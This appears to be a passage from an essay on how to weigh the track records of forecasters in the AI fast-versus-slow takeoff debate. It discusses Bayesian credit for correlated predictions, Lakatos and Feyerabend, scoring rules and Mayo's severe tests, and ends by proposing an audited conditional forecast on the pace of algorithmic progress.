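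| Chance that the forecasts followed from the theories (λ) | Gold on Yudkowsky's theory | Gold on Christiano's theory | Factor in favour of Yudkowsky's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 8% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 14% | 10% | 1.40 |
| 10% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 1.07 |

A factor of 1.05 corresponds to a λ of about 7%. Nobody can work out λ from the result, so forecasters should explain beforehand how the theory led them to the number. Neither man did this in much detail. Christiano expected the outcome to be mostly noise. In the comments on Jotto999's essay, he said such bets are rare because a forecast made quickly is likely to be wrong for reasons its author has not noticed, and because people hold a loss against someone more readily than they credit a win.

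Garfinkel was assessing Yudkowsky himself, and he concluded that people estimating AI risk should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's clearest examples were old predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

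These mistakes are evidence that Yudkowsky is overconfident about dramatic technological change, which is a reason to discount his confidence in a fast takeoff. But someone who has examined his argument about returns to self-improvement learns nothing more about those returns from his failed nanotechnology forecast. Only one of Garfinkel's six examples was mainly about takeoff, and he later said he would narrow his point about it. He thought very high confidence in a fast takeoff had been unreasonable in the 2000s because the arguments had large gaps. That criticism is about how strongly people believed the theory, so it could be right even if the theory is true.

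Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions in 2021, thought Garfinkel's conclusion was much too strong. People who break new ground will have mixed records, he argued, and most of those with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give considerable weight to his worldview as a whole. For example, suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the claims behind a research project and everyone else is 10% confident. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure and give it 30% of the weight:

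0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 20.5%

This is only about twice the 10% he would get if he ignored Yudkowsky, so he thought finding the right considerations mattered more than exact probabilities.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that exact probabilities can matter enormously. His example was preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction, which is worthwhile only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone should halve the value of this work, while someone who puts the chance at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, should divide it by 10,000. Ngo and Shah came closer to agreement when Ngo proposed dividing resources between worldviews according to their weights. Shah still thought the weights mattered, because cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources.

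Ngo's argument is a good reason to study the fast view seriously, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for his originality. But the argument gives little help in deciding how probable a fast takeoff is. Garfinkel pointed out that a pioneer may have believed something early because he needed less evidence than other people. A sceptic who was later persuaded has at least shown that he can change his mind.

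General technical expertise doesn't solve this problem either. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that experts disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they make different assumptions about history and technological change. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that the pace of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. An expert on coal would have had no special ability to judge that extrapolation.

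Using records on short-term questions to choose between forecasters is easier to justify. Jotto999 accepts that someone who is well calibrated about the next three years may be hopeless about the next thirty. But someone who is badly calibrated even over three years has given us less reason to trust them over thirty. This reasoning supports only a modest preference for the better-calibrated forecaster, and it doesn't extend to their theory unless the theory produced the forecasts.

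### Ten predictions that carry the weight of one

Most forecasts about AI depend on a few shared assumptions, such as whether computing power will keep growing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this problem in tests of AI forecasting systems. Many questions about American politics in 2025, for example, depended on who won the election in November 2024. One correct guess about the winner could let a system do well on dozens of these questions.

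Suppose theory A gives an 80% chance that computing power will keep growing quickly, and theory B gives 40%. Each makes predictions about ten benchmarks. They agree that each benchmark has a 95% chance of reaching its target if the growth continues and a 10% chance if it does not, and that the results are otherwise independent. For a single benchmark:

P_A = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%

P_B = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 44%

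If the benchmark reaches its target, A gains log₂(0.78/0.44), or 0.83 bits. A careless grader who sees all ten succeed will multiply this by ten and conclude that the odds have moved towards A by a factor of about 300. But the theories disagree only about computing power, so the correct calculation is:

P_A(all ten) = 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.10¹⁰ ≈ 47.9%

P_B(all ten) = 0.4 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.6 × 0.10¹⁰ ≈ 23.9%

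The factor is 2, or 1 bit.

| Successful predictions | Credit to A if we treat them as independent | Correct credit to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 bits | 0.83 bits |
| 2 | 1.65 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 10 | 8.26 bits | 1.00 bit |

Even a thousand successes of this kind could not favor A by more than 1 bit, because the shared assumption contributes only log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. The second success adds a little evidence by confirming that computing power grew, and later successes add almost no further evidence about the theories.

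A defender of A can fairly answer that predictions rarely depend this much on a shared assumption. To show this, she would need cases where the assumption came true and the theories still disagreed about what would follow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, which also makes it less likely that all the predictions depend on the same assumption. The takeoff debate has records from 2008, 2021 and 2025, but the success of large neural networks affects how most of the predictions in all three turned out. Dozens of correct forecasts about AI's abilities should therefore probably count as no more than a few independent tests.

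### When to stop waiting

Lakatos thought that a degenerating programme can recover, so his standard sets no point at which supporters of a programme should give up. Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that such a standard has practical force only with a time limit, because supporters can otherwise always say that a bad period is the beginning of a longer advance. But if a limit is set, a critic can ask why supporters should not wait a little longer. Lakatos had used the same argument against people who reject a theory at its first failed prediction.

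In his reply, Lakatos argued that philosophers can judge how a programme is doing at present but shouldn't tell scientists or funders what to do about it. Supporters of a degenerating programme may carry on as long as they admit its failures. Lakatos accepted that a false theory can keep making apparent progress for a long time if its defenders are resourceful and lucky, and he thought people could call an experiment crucial only long after it took place.

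Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to this objection in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend, and describes the problem as still open.

A government preparing for takeoff can't wait until after takeoff to learn which theory was right, but it can decide using probabilities. Suppose preparing for a fast takeoff costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if one happened. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 5%. An official who starts at 30% and then sees 3 bits of evidence against the fast view should lower this to 5.1%, which is still just enough to justify preparing. If preparation would prevent a loss of only 5 units, the threshold is 20%, and a single bit of evidence would change the decision by lowering the chance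 from 30% to 17.6%.

An official who must commit a budget by March therefore has the time limit that Lakatos left out, and can answer Feyerabend's question about waiting longer by pointing to the deadline. The deadline isn't evidence about whether the theory is true, and the official can restore the money if the programme recovers. Lakatos's separation of judging a programme from deciding whether to pursue it lets a funder call a theory degenerating and still pay for preparations that would matter greatly if it were right. His demand that supporters admit their failures is also important, because the official can't estimate the odds that a theory is right from a record that omits its failures.

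### Other standards

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 50% likely and says so scores 0.25 whether or not it happens. If she says 95% to look bold, her expected score is about 0.45.

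Such rules compare people much better than Lakatos's standard does, because they penalise overconfidence and leave little room for argument. But they treat a prediction about takeoff the same as one about next month's chip prices. They can also mislead when questions are correlated. If ten questions share one answer that is equally likely to be yes or no, someone who says 95% each time will beat an honest forecaster, who says 50%, on all ten half the time. Research on human forecasting contests has found that people can improve their chances of doing well by betting confidently on a factor that affects the answers to many questions.

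Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, instead holds that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Ordinary economic growth up to 2026 was not a severe test of gradualism, because Yudkowsky expected it too. The record of computer Go was a more severe test of the claim that progress is smooth, because people had chosen the measure before AlphaGo existed, and the claim failed that test.

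Mayo's requirement improves on Lakatos's by giving little credit to predictions that are new but almost certain to succeed whether the theory is right or wrong. But to know how severe a test is, we need to know what would probably have happened if the claim were false. In the takeoff debate, this usually means asking what the other side expected, which it often hasn't said.

We can also judge an argument directly, without knowing whether its author's other predictions came true. Yudkowsky once supported his view that insight is the main obstacle to building a system with human abilities by pointing out that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel was willing to accept that some program of about ten million lines could therefore be enough to produce one. But he noted that such a program might still need enormous computing power, so the genome's size doesn't show that insight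 is the main obstacle.

Where readers can judge the theory itself, that should come first. But an argument can be elegant and apparently valid and still be wrong about the world, so readers also need predictions. Conditional forecasts seem best suited to takeoff. They give the probability of one event if another happens first, and are scored only if that condition is met. Proponents of fast takeoff can use them to say what will happen after AI reaches a threshold without predicting when it will do so.

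### A forecast that would separate the two sides

Fast and slow views disagree about how quickly AI research would go from noticeably faster to extremely fast. One way to test this would be to forecast that if a leading company's software progress reaches five times its 2024 pace, it will reach twenty times its 2024 pace within six months.

Pace here means how quickly the company reduces the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At five times that pace, the computing power needed would fall about fourfold in three months (3^1.25). At twenty times, it would fall about 39-fold in two months (3^3.33).

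The six-month limit is deliberately shorter than current trends imply. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast assumed that the excess over normal speed in coding would double every five months. If the excess for overall software progress also doubled every five months, it would take about 11 months to grow from 4 to 19. If it grew as fast as AI's estimated effect on Anthropic's overall progress did between May and November 2026, it would take about seven and a half months.

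Both sides would agree on these rules beforehand:

1. An independent auditor keeps a secret set of tests covering four kinds of task, each with a fixed passing score. The company may not train the test models on the outputs of stronger models, since this would make them look cheaper to develop than they are.
2. The condition is met when the computing power needed falls at least fourfold in three months on three of the four kinds of task.
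3. The forecast resolves yes if it then falls at least 39-fold in any two months that end within the next six, again on three of the four. It also resolves yes if the company passes both marks in the same three months.
4. It resolves no if the six months end without this and the auditor has had full access.
5. It is void if no company meets the condition by the end of 2032, or if the auditor can't obtain the results.

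Suppose the fast side gives this a 60% chance and gradualists give it 15%. A yes would favor the fast side by 2 bits of evidence, and a no would favor the gradualists by about 1.1 bits. Years that pass before the condition is met would favor neither side. The forecast could also resolve while people were still around to see the result, unlike most bets Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed.

Christiano might not want to go as low as 15%, because he once described an extreme scenario with very short doubling times as unlikely but coherent. If so, he should state his higher probability in advance and accept a smaller gain if the forecast resolves no. A more serious difficulty is that a company in the middle of a fast takeoff might shut the auditor out. The forecast would then be voided, which would hide some cases that should have resolved yes. To reduce this risk, the company could deposit sealed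 results with a third party every month, starting well before it met the condition.

A yes would support *AI 2027* as well as Yudkowsky, since *AI 2027* also predicts that research will accelerate sharply once AI takes it over. The auditor could check Yudkowsky's claim that the gains stay local by running the same tests at the second-placed company to see whether it also reached twenty times the 2024 pace within three months of the leader. Hanson's theory implies that it probably would, while Yudkowsky's implies that it would not.
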